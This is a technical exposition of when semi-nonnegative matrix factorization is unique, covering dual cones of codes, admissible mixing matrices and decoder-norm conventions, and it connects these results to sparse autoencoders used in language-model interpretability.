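# When semi-nonnegative matrix factorization has a unique solution: conditions on the nonnegative codes

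## Semi-NMF, sparse autoencoders and the meaning of a unique factorization

Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (semi-NMF) approximates a d×n data matrix X, with one data point per column, by a product WH. The d×r matrix W can have entries of any sign, while the r×n matrix H has no negative entries (H ≥ 0). The factorization is exact when X = WH. The matrix W is the dictionary, and its columns w_1, …, w_r are the atoms. The matrix H holds the codes. Its j-th column lists how much of each atom goes into data point j, and its k-th row h_k, called a latent, contains the coefficients of atom k across all data points.

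Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, give an example small enough to check by hand:

```
        X                  W              H
[ -1   0  -1 ]       [ -1   0 ]     [ 1  0  1 ]
[  0  -1  -1 ]   =   [  0  -1 ]  ·  [ 0  1  1 ]
[  1   1   2 ]       [  1   1 ]
```

The third data point has the code (1, 1), so it is the sum of the two atoms: (−1, 0, 1) + (0, −1, 1) = (−1, −1, 2). The first latent is active on data points 1 and 3, and the second is active on data points 2 and 3.

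An exact factorization needs at least as many atoms as the rank of X, and Gillis and Kumar prove that semi-NMF needs at most one more. Rank(X) atoms are enough if and only if all the nonzero data points lie strictly inside some half-space. The points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) don't meet this condition because they surround the origin, so their nonnegative combinations fill the plane. The nonnegative combinations of two atoms can fill only a wedge, so these points need three atoms although their rank is two. Most of the theory of uniqueness concerns the case r = rank(X), where the atoms are linearly independent.

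### Origins, and the contrast with ordinary NMF

The older method, nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF), requires both factors to be nonnegative, so it suits only nonnegative data. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) traces it to chemistry and remote sensing in the 1990s. It became famous in 1999, when Lee and Seung ran it on photographs of faces and obtained atoms that looked like noses, ears and eyes.

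*Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) introduced semi-NMF to extend this approach to data of mixed sign. The motivation was k-means clustering, which assigns each data point to one of r clusters and approximates it by the cluster's centroid. If the columns of W are the centroids and each column of H has a single 1 marking that data point's cluster, with 0s elsewhere, the k-means objective is ‖X − WH‖². The centroids can have entries of either sign, while the memberships in H are 0 or 1. Semi-NMF allows the memberships to be any nonnegative numbers, so its best achievable fit is at least as good as that of k-means.

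Ding and colleagues tested semi-NMF on a 5×7 matrix with two clusters. It left a residual of 0.27944, compared with 0.27940 for the singular value decomposition, which gives the best two-component fit when neither factor has a sign constraint. Despite the nearly equal residuals, the two dictionaries differed. The semi-NMF atoms were also 0.53 away from the k-means centroids. A more constrained variant, whose atoms had to be weighted averages of data points, came within 0.08 of the centroids but fitted slightly worse. Closeness of fit therefore appears to be a poor guide to which atoms a method has found.

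In ordinary NMF, the sign constraint on the dictionary helps make the factorization unique. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022) gives a 4×4 matrix that has only one NMF with three atoms, apart from reordering and rescaling. Two of its atoms are (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Adding the second latent's codes to the first latent's and subtracting the first atom from the second leaves the product unchanged and the codes nonnegative, but the second atom becomes (0, 0, 1, −1). Semi-NMF allows this negative entry, so the matrix no longer has a unique factorization.

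For a matrix of rank two and two atoms, Gillis and Rajkó give an exact condition for NMF to be unique: each latent must have a positive entry where the other has a zero, and so must each atom. In semi-NMF, the dictionary's entries can have any sign, so the requirement on the atoms no longer applies and all the conditions are on the codes.

### Sparse autoencoders have the same form

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that interpretability researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, in order to break each activation vector into a few recurring components. In the standard version, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write it, an encoder turns the activation x into a code z, and a decoder turns the code into a reconstruction x̂:

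z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus λ‖z‖₁, a penalty on total activation that pushes most entries of the code z to zero. The TopK version drops the penalty, keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero.

If the columns of X are n activation vectors with b_pre subtracted, and the columns of H are their codes, the decoder equation becomes X ≈ W_dec H with H ≥ 0, which is semi-NMF with W = W_dec. TopK alone can keep negative entries, so Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU, though they observe that the k largest entries are almost always positive. Some newer designs allow negative codes and so are not semi-NMF. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses an activation function that keeps the k entries of largest absolute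 value together with their signs.

The connection between semi-NMF and sparse autoencoders is well known in the field. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) places both in a single dictionary-learning framework for vision models. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) apply semi-NMF, rather than an autoencoder, directly to the activations inside a language model's MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately. They prefer semi-NMF to NMF because those activations often include both positive and negative values.

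Two differences between the methods affect uniqueness. The first is the encoder. A semi-NMF algorithm may choose any nonnegative code for each data point x, whereas a sparse autoencoder must compute the code from x with one matrix multiplication and a threshold. Nelson and colleagues argue that this encoder is too simple to find the best sparse code for a given dictionary. When the atoms are linearly independent, the restriction is harmless because exact codes are a linear function of the data, H = W⁺X, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. A ReLU encoder with W_enc = W⁺ and no biases reproduces these codes.

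The other difference is the size of the dictionary. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that the number of latents is usually a whole multiple of the number of dimensions. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. Such a dictionary is overcomplete, so its atoms are linearly dependent and one activation can have several codes even when the dictionary is fixed.

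### What a second factorization does to a label

The 3×3 example has another exact factorization with two atoms. Add the second row of H to the first, and subtract the first atom from the second:

```
        X                  W'             H'
[ -1   0  -1 ]       [ -1   1 ]     [ 1  1  2 ]
[  0  -1  -1 ]   =   [  0  -1 ]  ·  [ 0  1  1 ]
[  1   1   2 ]       [  1   0 ]
```

Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the inputs on which it is most active. Shafran and colleagues, for instance, gave a language model the text passages with the largest coefficients and asked it for a description; it described one latent of Llama 3.1 as "the word 'resonate'". Labels therefore come from the rows of H. Interventions use the columns of W, since a researcher steers a network by adding a multiple of an atom to its activations.

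In the example, the first latent keeps its atom but becomes active on all three data points instead of two, so it would probably get a different label. The second latent keeps its codes, and hence its label, but its atom changes from (0, −1, 1) to (1, −1, 0), so steering with it would push the network in a different direction under the same label. Both factorizations reproduce X exactly and nothing in the data favours either, so a label describes a latent in only one of several possible factorizations.

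The same worry appears in the literature on sparse autoencoders. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that many pairs of dictionary and codes can produce the same reconstruction, especially when the dictionary is overcomplete. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, suggest that some of the variation arises where a concept occupies a curved surface in activation space, because different sets of atoms can cover that surface equally well. Barez and colleagues therefore advise researchers to present the features they find as one valid approximate decomposition rather than as the true features.

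Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018) illustrate why uniqueness matters in practice by comparing two methods for finding five topics in 1,683 news articles. Latent Dirichlet allocation, which has no known guarantee of uniqueness, scattered words about the 1998 White House scandal over several topics. The other method has a guarantee under mild conditions, and each of its topics matched a single news story. The methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot prove that uniqueness made the difference, but it shows roughly what mixed factors look like to a reader.

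### Essential uniqueness, and recovery of the truth

Some changes to a factorization are harmless. One can list the latents in another order, or double a row of H and halve the matching atom. Gillis and Rajkó therefore call an exact NMF essentially unique when every other exact NMF of the same size has the form

W' = WΠD,  H' = D⁻¹ΠᵀH,

where Π is a permutation matrix and D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. The definition carries over to semi-NMF unchanged. The scaling has to be positive because a negative factor would make the codes negative. Nelson and colleagues, whose codes may have either sign, count a change of sign as harmless too.

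By this standard the 3×3 example is not essentially unique, so choosing between its factorizations requires a further selection rule. Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos (2017), in *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, include such a rule in their definition of identifiability, which asks whether the exact factorization that minimises some function g(W, H) is essentially unique. They point out that the same model can have a unique solution under one rule and not under another. In the example, the rule "fewest nonzero codes" selects the first factorization, which has four nonzeros, over the second, which has five. Apart from reorderings and rescalings of the first, every other exact factorization with two atoms has more than four nonzeros.

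A unique solution need not be the true one. If some process generated the data from the second pair, W' and H', the rule of fewest nonzeros would still return the first pair, which would be wrong, on every run. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, therefore call a problem well posed only if the model generated the data and the algorithm recovers the factors that did so. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) draws this distinction between statistical identifiability, which means that independent fits agree with one another, and structural identifiability, which means that they agree with the process that generated the data.

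Nelson and colleagues use the statistical notion because they can test it by training an autoencoder twice, without knowing the language model's true concepts, which nobody has. They also call it a prerequisite for the other notion. If two runs differ by more than a harmless change, at least one has missed the truth, but two runs that agree may both have missed it. Uniqueness implies recovery only under the further assumptions that a true pair exists and that the selection rule ranks it first.

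### Cones and dual cones

Conditions on the codes are easiest to state geometrically. The cone of the codes consists of all nonnegative combinations of the columns of H:

cone(H) = {Hθ : θ ≥ 0}.

With two latents, each data point's code is an arrow from the origin into the upper right quarter of the plane, and the cone is the wedge between the two outermost arrows. The arrows' lengths don't affect the wedge. In the 3×3 example, the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie along the axes, so the wedge is the whole quarter.

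The dual cone consists of all vectors whose inner product with every column of H is nonnegative:

cone(H)* = {y : yᵀx ≥ 0 for every x in cone(H)}.

In the plane, the dual cone consists of the arrows that make an angle of at most 90 degrees with every code. When the codes fill the quarter-plane, the dual cone is that same quarter-plane. The codes (2, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2) span a narrower wedge, about 37 degrees wide. Their dual cone spans about 143 degrees, from (2, −1) to (−1, 2), so it extends beyond the quarter-plane on both sides. In any dimension, if one cone contains another, the dual of the larger cone lies inside the dual of the smaller one.

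Since the codes are nonnegative, every data point lies in the cone of the atoms. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018) describe factorization as the search for a cone with r edges that encloses the data. Usually many such cones exist. NMF allows only those inside the nonnegative orthant, where no coordinate is negative, but semi-NMF has no such limit.

This freedom permits any row of codes yᵀH with y in the dual cone, because such a row has no negative entries. With the three codes above, y = (2, −1) gives twice the first latent minus the second, which is (3, 1, 0). This is a valid new latent with a zero entry, which neither original latent has.

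## Why a free signed dictionary leaves every condition on the codes

In an exact factorization X = WH with r = rank(X) atoms, any vector y in the dual cone of the codes gives one valid row of new codes, yᵀH. An alternative factorization needs r such rows and a dictionary that still reproduces X. Elementary linear algebra shows which sets of rows allow such a dictionary, and the condition does not depend on W.

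### The mixing matrix

Let X = W'H' be another exact factorization with r atoms. Since X has rank r and a product can't have a higher rank than either of its factors, W, H, W' and H' all have rank r. The column space of X lies in the span of the atoms of W, and both have dimension r, so they are equal. The same is true for W', so the two dictionaries span the same space, and each atom of W is a linear combination of the atoms of W'. Let Q be the r×r matrix of coefficients, so that W = W'Q. Q is invertible because W has rank r.

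Substituting W'Q for W in X = WH gives W'QH = W'H'. The atoms of W' are linearly independent, so W' cancels from both sides, which leaves

H' = QH,  W' = WQ⁻¹.

Conversely, every invertible Q gives (WQ⁻¹)(QH) = WH = X. Semi-NMF allows the dictionary WQ⁻¹ to have entries of any sign, so the only remaining requirement is QH ≥ 0. If q_i is the i-th row of Q written as a column, the i-th row of QH is q_iᵀH, which has no negative entries exactly when q_i lies in cone(H)*, the dual cone of the codes. The exact factorizations of X with r atoms thus correspond one to one with the invertible matrices whose rows all lie in cone(H)*. We call these matrices admissible.

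This description does not involve W, so two datasets with the same codes have the same admissible matrices even if their dictionaries are entirely different, provided that the atoms in each dictionary are linearly independent. In 2017, Fu and colleagues used this step to prove a uniqueness theorem that assumes nothing else about the dictionary.

W also drops out because the latents determine it. The rows of QH are combinations of the rows of H, so they stay in the row space of X. Any r linearly independent nonnegative vectors from that space can serve as the latents H' of an exact semi-NMF, because the least-squares dictionary W' = XH'⁺ then fits X exactly.

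The argument requires r = rank(X). In *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2016) distinguish the ambiguity that comes from an invertible Q from the ambiguity that arises when two dictionaries span different spaces. The second kind can arise only when there are more atoms than the rank of X.

### Every nonnegative mixing matrix is admissible

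The product of two nonnegative matrices is nonnegative, so every invertible Q without negative entries is admissible for any nonnegative codes H. For r ≥ 2, many such matrices do more than reorder and rescale the latents. A simple example is the identity matrix with one positive number added off the diagonal. Because H has rank r, different matrices Q give different codes QH, so no reordering and rescaling of the latents gives the same codes as this Q.

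Plain semi-NMF, which requires only an exact fit and nonnegative codes, is therefore never essentially unique when r ≥ 2. The proof uses only the sign and rank of the codes, so this holds however sparse or widely scattered they are.

The set of alternatives is also large. An invertible matrix with strictly positive entries stays admissible under any small change to its entries, which gives r² degrees of freedom. Rescaling the latents accounts for r of them, leaving r(r − 1), or 2 for two latents and 999,000 for 1,000 latents.

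The result appears in print for a slightly more restrictive model. In simplex-structured matrix factorization, the dictionary is free and the codes are nonnegative, but the code of each data point must also sum to one. Vu Thanh, Gillis and Lecron (2022), in *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization*, state that this model is never identifiable without further requirements, and they write down a family of alternatives. For any α ≥ 0, replace each atom w_k and each data point's code h by

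w_k(α) = w_k + α(w_k − w̄),  h(α) = (h + (α/r)𝟏) / (1 + α),

where w̄ is the average of the atoms and 𝟏 is the vector of ones. The atoms move outwards from their average while the codes move towards an even mixture, and the two movements cancel. With two atoms and α = 1, a data point equal to w_1 changes its code from (1, 0) to (0.75, 0.25). The new atoms are 1.5w_1 − 0.5w_2 and 1.5w_2 − 0.5w_1, and three quarters of the one plus a quarter of the other is again w_1. For every α > 0 all the new codes are strictly positive. A factorization whose codes are almost all zeros therefore has exact competitors whose codes contain no zeros at all.

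An algorithm by Gillis and Kumar illustrates the same freedom. It starts from any factorization X = AB with r = rank(X), such as one from the singular value decomposition, where B has mixed signs. When r atoms are enough for a semi-NMF, some combination yᵀB of the rows of B is positive at every nonzero data point. The algorithm flips the sign of any row of B that has no positive entry. It then adds enough of yᵀB to each row to remove the negative entries, and adjusts A so that the product is still X. The result is an exact semi-NMF, but it depends on the choice of y. Gillis and Kumar note that different solvers usually return different solutions. They also question what semi-NMF contributes for nonnegative data, since a simple transformation of the singular value decomposition usually solves it. They suggest imposing further structure on the factors, such as sparse codes.

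Conditions on the codes can shrink the admissible set, but only to a limited extent. Suppose the codes are separable, meaning that each latent is the only active one at some data point. If only latent k is active at data point j, with coefficient c > 0, then the j-th column of QH is c times the k-th column of Q. Requiring QH ≥ 0 therefore makes that column of Q nonnegative. This holds for every k, so separable codes leave exactly the invertible nonnegative matrices. Fu and colleagues describe this geometrically in their 2018 survey: the cone of separable codes is the entire nonnegative orthant, which is its own dual cone.

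No codes can reduce the set further, because a nonnegative matrix always keeps nonnegative codes nonnegative. Codes that are not separable also allow matrices with negative entries. For example, the codes (2, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2) from the previous section allow a matrix with the row (2, −1).

In every alternative factorization that separability still allows, each new latent is a sum of original latents with nonnegative weights, so it is active wherever any original latent with positive weight is active. Since W = W'Q, every original atom is a nonnegative combination of the new atoms, so the cone of the new atoms contains the original cone. A rule that prefers narrower latents or a smaller cone could therefore help distinguish the original factorization from these alternatives, but exact fit alone cannot.

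### An example with two latents

Let W be the identity matrix and let the three data points have the codes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1):

```
      X               W            H
[ 1  0  1 ]   =   [ 1  0 ]  ·  [ 1  0  1 ]
[ 0  1  1 ]       [ 0  1 ]     [ 0  1  1 ]
```

These codes are separable, since the first data point uses only the first latent and the second uses only the second. Now take the following nonnegative Q, whose inverse has a negative entry:

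```
Q = [ 1  1 ]       Q⁻¹ = [ 1 -1 ]
    [ 0  1 ]             [ 0  1 ]
```

Multiplying out WQ⁻¹ and QH gives the second factorization:

```
      X               W'           H'
[ 1  0  1 ]   =   [ 1 -1 ]  ·  [ 1  1  2 ]
[ 0  1  1 ]       [ 0  1 ]     [ 0  1  1 ]
```

The original atoms are e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1). The new atoms are e₁ and e₂ − e₁, and the new codes are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). The second data point, e₂, was a single atom before and is now the sum of both new atoms, e₁ + (e₂ − e₁).

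The 3×3 example in the previous section used this H, and the same Q produced its second factorization. That example's dictionary is very different from the identity matrix, but the same matrices are admissible in both cases.

With only two latents one can draw the whole set of alternatives. Apart from reordering and rescaling, every admissible Q for these codes has the form

```
Q = [ 1-α    α  ]
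    [  β    1-β ]
```

with α ≥ 0, β ≥ 0 and α + β < 1. These values fill a triangle in the plane. The original factorization sits at the corner α = β = 0, and the alternative above, after rescaling, sits at α = 1/2, β = 0.

### Why ordinary NMF can be unique

NMF also requires WQ⁻¹ ≥ 0. In the example, W is the identity matrix, so W' is Q⁻¹, and its entry of −1 rules out the second factorization. An NMF of this X with two atoms needs both Q and Q⁻¹ to be nonnegative, and only reorderings and rescalings satisfy that.

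To see why, let P = Q⁻¹ and suppose that row i of Q had two positive entries, in columns j and k. Since QP is the identity matrix, row i of Q times any column l ≠ i of P is zero. All the terms in that sum are nonnegative, so P has zeros at positions (j, l) and (k, l) for every l ≠ i. Rows j and k of P could then be nonzero only in column i, which would make them proportional and P not invertible. Each row of Q therefore has a single positive entry, and because Q is invertible, no two rows have it in the same column, so Q only reorders and rescales the latents.

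So the example has exactly one NMF with two atoms but a whole triangle of semi-NMFs. For a general nonnegative W, NMF adds the requirement that each column of Q⁻¹ lie in the dual cone of the rows of W, which mirrors the requirement on the codes. If every atom also has a coordinate at which it is the only nonzero atom, Q⁻¹ must be nonnegative. This proves the theorem, stated by Gillis and Rajkó, that an NMF is essentially unique when both factors are separable.

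Moussaoui, Brie and Idier, in *Non-Negative Source Separation* (2005), work out the full range of solutions for two latents, using the parameters α and β above. Their formulas show which factor supplies which limit. Nonnegative codes give only lower bounds on α and β. Both bounds equal zero when the codes are separable, and otherwise at least one is negative. The upper bounds come from the dictionary:

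α ≤ min over i of W_i2 / (W_i1 + W_i2),  β ≤ min over i of W_i1 / (W_i1 + W_i2).

They tested this on synthetic data resembling chemical spectra, with two sources of 500 samples each and ten mixtures. The range was −0.0163 to 0.1898 for α and −0.0198 to 0.1924 for β. If the mixing coefficients could have had any sign, only α + β < 1 would have limited α and β from above, and the region of solutions in the (α, β) plane would have been about twelve times as large.

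Zeros in the dictionary help by blocking the step that produced the second factorizations in the previous section. For any two latents i and j and any ε > 0, that step is

w_i(h_i + εh_j) + (w_j − εw_i)h_j = w_i h_i + w_j h_j.

The addition always keeps the codes nonnegative. In NMF the subtraction is valid for a small enough ε whenever atom j is positive at every coordinate where atom i is positive. Gillis and Rajkó use this kind of step to prove that, in a unique NMF, no atom's support contains another's, and that the same holds for the latents. In semi-NMF the subtraction is valid for every pair of atoms and every ε, so zeros in the dictionary cannot prevent it.

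With three or more latents, this condition on supports is not enough even for NMF. Pan and Doshi-Velez reproduce an example by Laurberg and colleagues in which no support in either factor contains another. The example still has a second NMF, given by the matrix Q that subtracts each latent from two thirds of the sum of all three.

The classical theorems that guarantee a unique NMF all restrict the dictionary as well as the codes, as Fu and colleagues observed in 2017. Donoho and Stodden considered images made of several parts, each of which can appear in several positions. They restricted the codes by requiring the data to include every combination of positions, and the dictionary by requiring each part in each position to have a pixel of its own. Laurberg and colleagues assumed separable codes and a particular arrangement of zeros in the dictionary. Huang and colleagues replaced separability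 with a weaker condition called sufficient scattering, but required it of both factors.

An example by Vu Thanh and colleagues shows what happens when only the codes meet that weaker condition:

```
      [ 1  3  3  1  0  0 ]            [ 2  3  3  2  0  0 ]
H  =  [ 3  1  0  0  1  3 ]      Wᵀ =  [ 3  2  0  0  2  3 ]
      [ 0  0  1  3  3  1 ]            [ 0  0  2  3  3  2 ]
```

The two matrices have zeros in the same places, but the 2s in the dictionary leave it less scattered than the codes. Vu Thanh and colleagues exhibit a second NMF of the product WH, and the mixing matrix that leads to it is

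```
            [  3  -1   3 ]
Q  =  1/4 · [  3   3  -1 ]
            [ -1   3   3 ]
```

Each row of this Q subtracts a quarter of one latent, yet QH and WQ⁻¹ are both nonnegative. The factorization becomes unique again if one scales the codes to sum to one and caps the dictionary entries at 3. This too relies on the dictionary, whose entries can now equal an upper bound as well as a lower one.

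### What can take the place of a restriction on the dictionary

Semi-NMF drops all of these restrictions, so it needs another way to select among the admissible matrices. Dorrell and colleagues argue that matrix factorization in general is a useful problem only if constraints limit the possible factorizations or a penalty selects among them. In semi-NMF, the nonnegativity of the codes is such a constraint, but it is never enough on its own to make the factorization unique.

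What looks like a condition on the codes can include a selection rule. *Nonnegative matrix factorizations and related compositional models* (Qi, van der Heijden and Prins, 2025) states a theorem that NMF is unique when the factor holding the mixing weights is separable, without requiring the other factor to be separable. The theorem would be false if it covered all competing factorizations. For example, suppose the atoms are (2, 1) and (1, 2), with the separable codes of the two-latent example. Subtracting half the first atom from the second gives (0, 1.5), and the first latent's codes become (1, 0.5, 1.5). This is another valid NMF, but its codes are no longer separable. The theorem holds if every competitor must also have separable codes, but that requirement is a selection rule.

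In that form the theorem carries over to semi-NMF. If H and QH are both separable, the cone of each is the whole nonnegative orthant, so Q maps the orthant onto itself. Both Q and Q⁻¹ are then nonnegative, so Q can only reorder and rescale the rows of H. A data matrix of rank r therefore has at most one semi-NMF with r atoms and separable codes, up to reordering and rescaling, whatever the dictionary.

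However, the rule recovers the true factorization only if the true codes are separable. Suppose the true codes are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2), with atoms w_1 and w_2. The same data also have the separable codes (1, 0), (1/3, 1/3) and (0, 1), with atoms 2w_1 + w_2 and w_1 + 2w_2, and the rule selects this factorization instead. A useful uniqueness theorem for semi-NMF therefore needs both a selection rule and a condition on H under which the rule selects the true factorization.

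Some rules for choosing among solutions can still leave more than one. Qi and colleagues describe latent budget analysis, a method from the social sciences that has the same form as NMF except that the mixing weights of each data point, and the entries of each component, sum to one. Its users have long known that the solution is ambiguous, so they choose the components that are as similar or as different as possible. With two components, either choice gives a unique solution. With more than two, several solutions can tie for the smallest or largest total distance between components.

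For ordinary NMF, the rule for choosing the dictionary also determines which factor must meet the condition. *Minimum-volume* methods choose the dictionary whose atoms span the least volume, and their guarantee requires the codes to be scattered. *Identification of NMF by choosing maximum-volume basis vectors* (2026) chooses the dictionary whose atoms span the most volume and requires the dictionary to be scattered instead, which suits heavily mixed data whose codes contain few zeros.

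Semi-NMF cannot use the reversed rule of maximising volume. In Vu Thanh and colleagues' family of alternative factorizations for codes that sum to one, the volume spanned by the atoms grows by a factor of (1 + α)^(r−1). Nothing limits α when the dictionary is free, so no dictionary has the largest volume. Minimising volume can work, but only if something fixes the lengths of the atoms, because otherwise scaling the atoms down and the codes up shrinks the volume towards zero.

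## Scaling and order: what decoder-norm conventions fix

No condition on the codes can rule out rescaling or reordering the latents. Researchers fix the scale by convention and deal with the order by matching latents between runs. The choice of scale usually makes no substantive difference, but under some training losses it changes what the autoencoder learns.

### Free scale, fixed sign

For any latent k and any c > 0,

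w_k h_k = (w_k / c)(c·h_k).

The mixing matrix Q for such a rescaling is diagonal, with the factors c on its diagonal. Rescaling doesn't change a latent's label, because the same inputs still activate it most strongly, but it can change how activations compare between latents. For example, an activation of 5 on an atom of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.5 to the reconstruction, while an activation of 1 on an atom of length 2 adds a vector of length 2. It is better to compare the activation times the atom's length, which does not depend on c.

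Since c cannot be negative, the direction of an atom is meaningful, unlike that of a singular vector, which one can always reverse. For the same reason, a concept with two opposite poles needs two latents, whose atoms point in opposite directions.

A free decoder bias b opens a loophole. If latent k never exceeds some value M, then at every data point

w_k h_k + b = (−w_k)(M − h_k) + (b + M·w_k),

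and the reversed latent M − h_k is nonnegative. It is active wherever the original is below M, which for a sparse latent means almost everywhere. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and found that the latents that recur in nearly every run are active on 0.44% of tokens on average. Reversing such a latent would typically make it active on more than 99% of tokens, so any rule that favours sparse codes excludes the reversal.

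### Fixing the norms leaves the mixing

The usual convention gives every atom length 1. This removes the r degrees of freedom in Q that only rescale latents and leaves the r(r − 1) that mix them.

No mixing alternative disappears. Take any admissible Q and let D be the diagonal matrix that holds the lengths of the atoms in WQ⁻¹. The matrix DQ is admissible too, because D only multiplies the rows of QH by positive numbers, and its dictionary WQ⁻¹D⁻¹ has atoms of length 1. In the two-latent example, the second factorization had the atoms (1, 0) and (−1, 1). Shortening the second atom to length 1 and multiplying its codes by √2 gives

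```
      X                W'                  H'
[ 1  0  1 ]   =   [ 1  -0.71 ]  ·  [ 1   1     2    ]
[ 0  1  1 ]       [ 0   0.71 ]     [ 0   1.41  1.41 ]
```

Both this factorization and the original satisfy the convention.

Some selection rules, such as least volume, work only if the convention fixes the scale of the codes instead of the atoms. Subtracting t times the first atom from the second and rescaling the result to length 1 keeps the codes nonnegative but reduces the area spanned by the two atoms to 1/√(1 + t²). This area approaches zero as t grows, so the least-volume rule has no solution here with unit-norm atoms.

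### How the training losses respond to rescaling

A sparse autoencoder has the same freedom of scale as semi-NMF, even though an encoder computes its codes. Multiplying one encoder row and its bias by a positive c multiplies the latent by c, because ReLU(ca) = c·ReLU(a), and dividing the corresponding decoder column by c restores the reconstruction. Whether this freedom matters depends on the loss.

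With a plain L1 penalty λ‖z‖₁ and free decoder norms, multiplying all codes by 0.01 and all atoms by 100 cuts the penalty to a hundredth without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents. Repeating this brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero, so the loss does not favour sparse codes. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason for constraining the norms. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) traces the constraint to a 2023 recipe by the AI company Anthropic, which held every decoder column at length 1.

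The training code resets each column to length 1 after every update. This interferes with Adam, the usual optimiser, because Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, and these still include the changes in length that the reset cancels. Gao and colleagues therefore remove the part of each column's gradient that is parallel to the column. For a column u of length 1 with gradient g, the corrected gradient is g − (gᵀu)u.

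The L1 penalty also shrinks the latents, and unit norms do not prevent this. With a single latent that should equal 1, an atom of length 1 and λ = 1, the loss (1 − z)² + z is smallest at z = 1/2, so the autoencoder reconstructs half the true value. Unlike rescaling, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged, shrinkage makes it worse.

**Norm-weighted L1.** The April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) dropped the constraint and changed the penalty. Each activation now counts in proportion to the length of its atom:

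loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_k z_k‖w_k‖.

Rescaling multiplies z_k by c and divides ‖w_k‖ by c, so the loss stays the same. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) named the penalty in this loss the reparameterisation-invariant L1 penalty. The atoms can take any length during training. Anthropic sets the scale afterwards by "folding" the norms into the encoder, which multiplies each encoder row and its bias by ‖w_k‖ and divides the decoder column by the same amount. The folded autoencoder computes the same reconstructions with atoms of length 1.

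Anthropic considered this the most important change from its 2023 recipe, though it had not tested every change separately. The two losses have the same best solutions apart from scale, because after folding, the norm-weighted penalty is the plain L1 penalty. Any advantage must therefore come from easier optimisation. A test in *Jumping Ahead* fits this explanation. Rajamanoharan and colleagues put the norm-weighted penalty into Gated autoencoders, which use separate steps to decide whether a latent is active and how strongly. They obtained a similar trade-off between sparsity and accuracy but no longer needed to reinitialise latents that had stopped activating. They had also changed an auxiliary loss, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement. Whether the penalty also selects among mixings is best discussed with the other sparsity rules.

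The scale of the data still affects the loss. Doubling every activation vector quadruples the squared error but only doubles the penalty, so the same λ has less influence. Anthropic therefore rescales each dataset so that the vectors' average length is √d, where d is the number of dimensions.

**L0 with JumpReLU.** The L0 penalty counts active latents, so the size of their activations does not affect it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues combine it with JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero unless its input exceeds its learned threshold θ_k. Rescaling a latent therefore leaves the loss unchanged only if its threshold changes by the same factor. For example, if a latent has an input of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.2, halving its encoder row but not its threshold would reduce the input to 0.15 and switch the latent off.

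Training is more sensitive to scale than the loss is. A count changes in jumps, so it gives no gradient for the thresholds. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate a gradient from the data points whose inputs fall within a narrow window around the threshold, and a width of 0.001 worked well for them. If a latent's inputs and threshold grow tenfold but the window doesn't, only about a tenth as many data points fall inside it, which makes the estimate noisier.

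Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) uses JumpReLU with a smoother substitute for the count:

λ Σ_k tanh(4·z_k‖w_k‖).

This penalty depends only on the length of each latent's contribution, so it too is invariant. A contribution of length 0.1 adds 0.38 to the penalty (before multiplying by λ), one of length 1 adds 0.999, and longer ones add almost exactly 1. The decoder norms are unconstrained during training, as in the 2024 recipe, and Anthropic folds them in at the end. Its published formulas cover the encoder weights, the biases and the decoder, but omit the thresholds. The thresholds need to be scaled by the same factor ‖w_k‖, or some latents will switch on or off at the wrong inputs.

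A TopK autoencoder has no penalty pushing its codes towards zero, but scale still matters because it decides which latents count as the largest. Suppose k = 1 and two latents have activations of 3 and 2, with atoms of length 1 and 2. TopK keeps the first latent, although the second would contribute a longer vector, 4 against 3. If we first rescale both atoms to length 1 and adjust the activations to compensate, the activations become 3 and 4, and TopK keeps the second. The two autoencoders would give the same reconstruction without the selection step, but with it their reconstructions differ. Only rescaling all latents by the same factor always leaves the selection unchanged.

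Gao and colleagues say unit decoder norms are necessary for L1 autoencoders (unless the penalty includes the norms) but optional for TopK. They used unit norms with TopK anyway because the reconstruction error was slightly lower. In *Llama Scope*, a set of 256 autoencoders for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) instead multiply each activation by its decoder norm before picking the k largest, which makes the selection independent of scale. They fold the norms in after training. They suspected that removing part of the gradient, as the unit-norm recipe requires, adds noise to Adam's averages and slows training.

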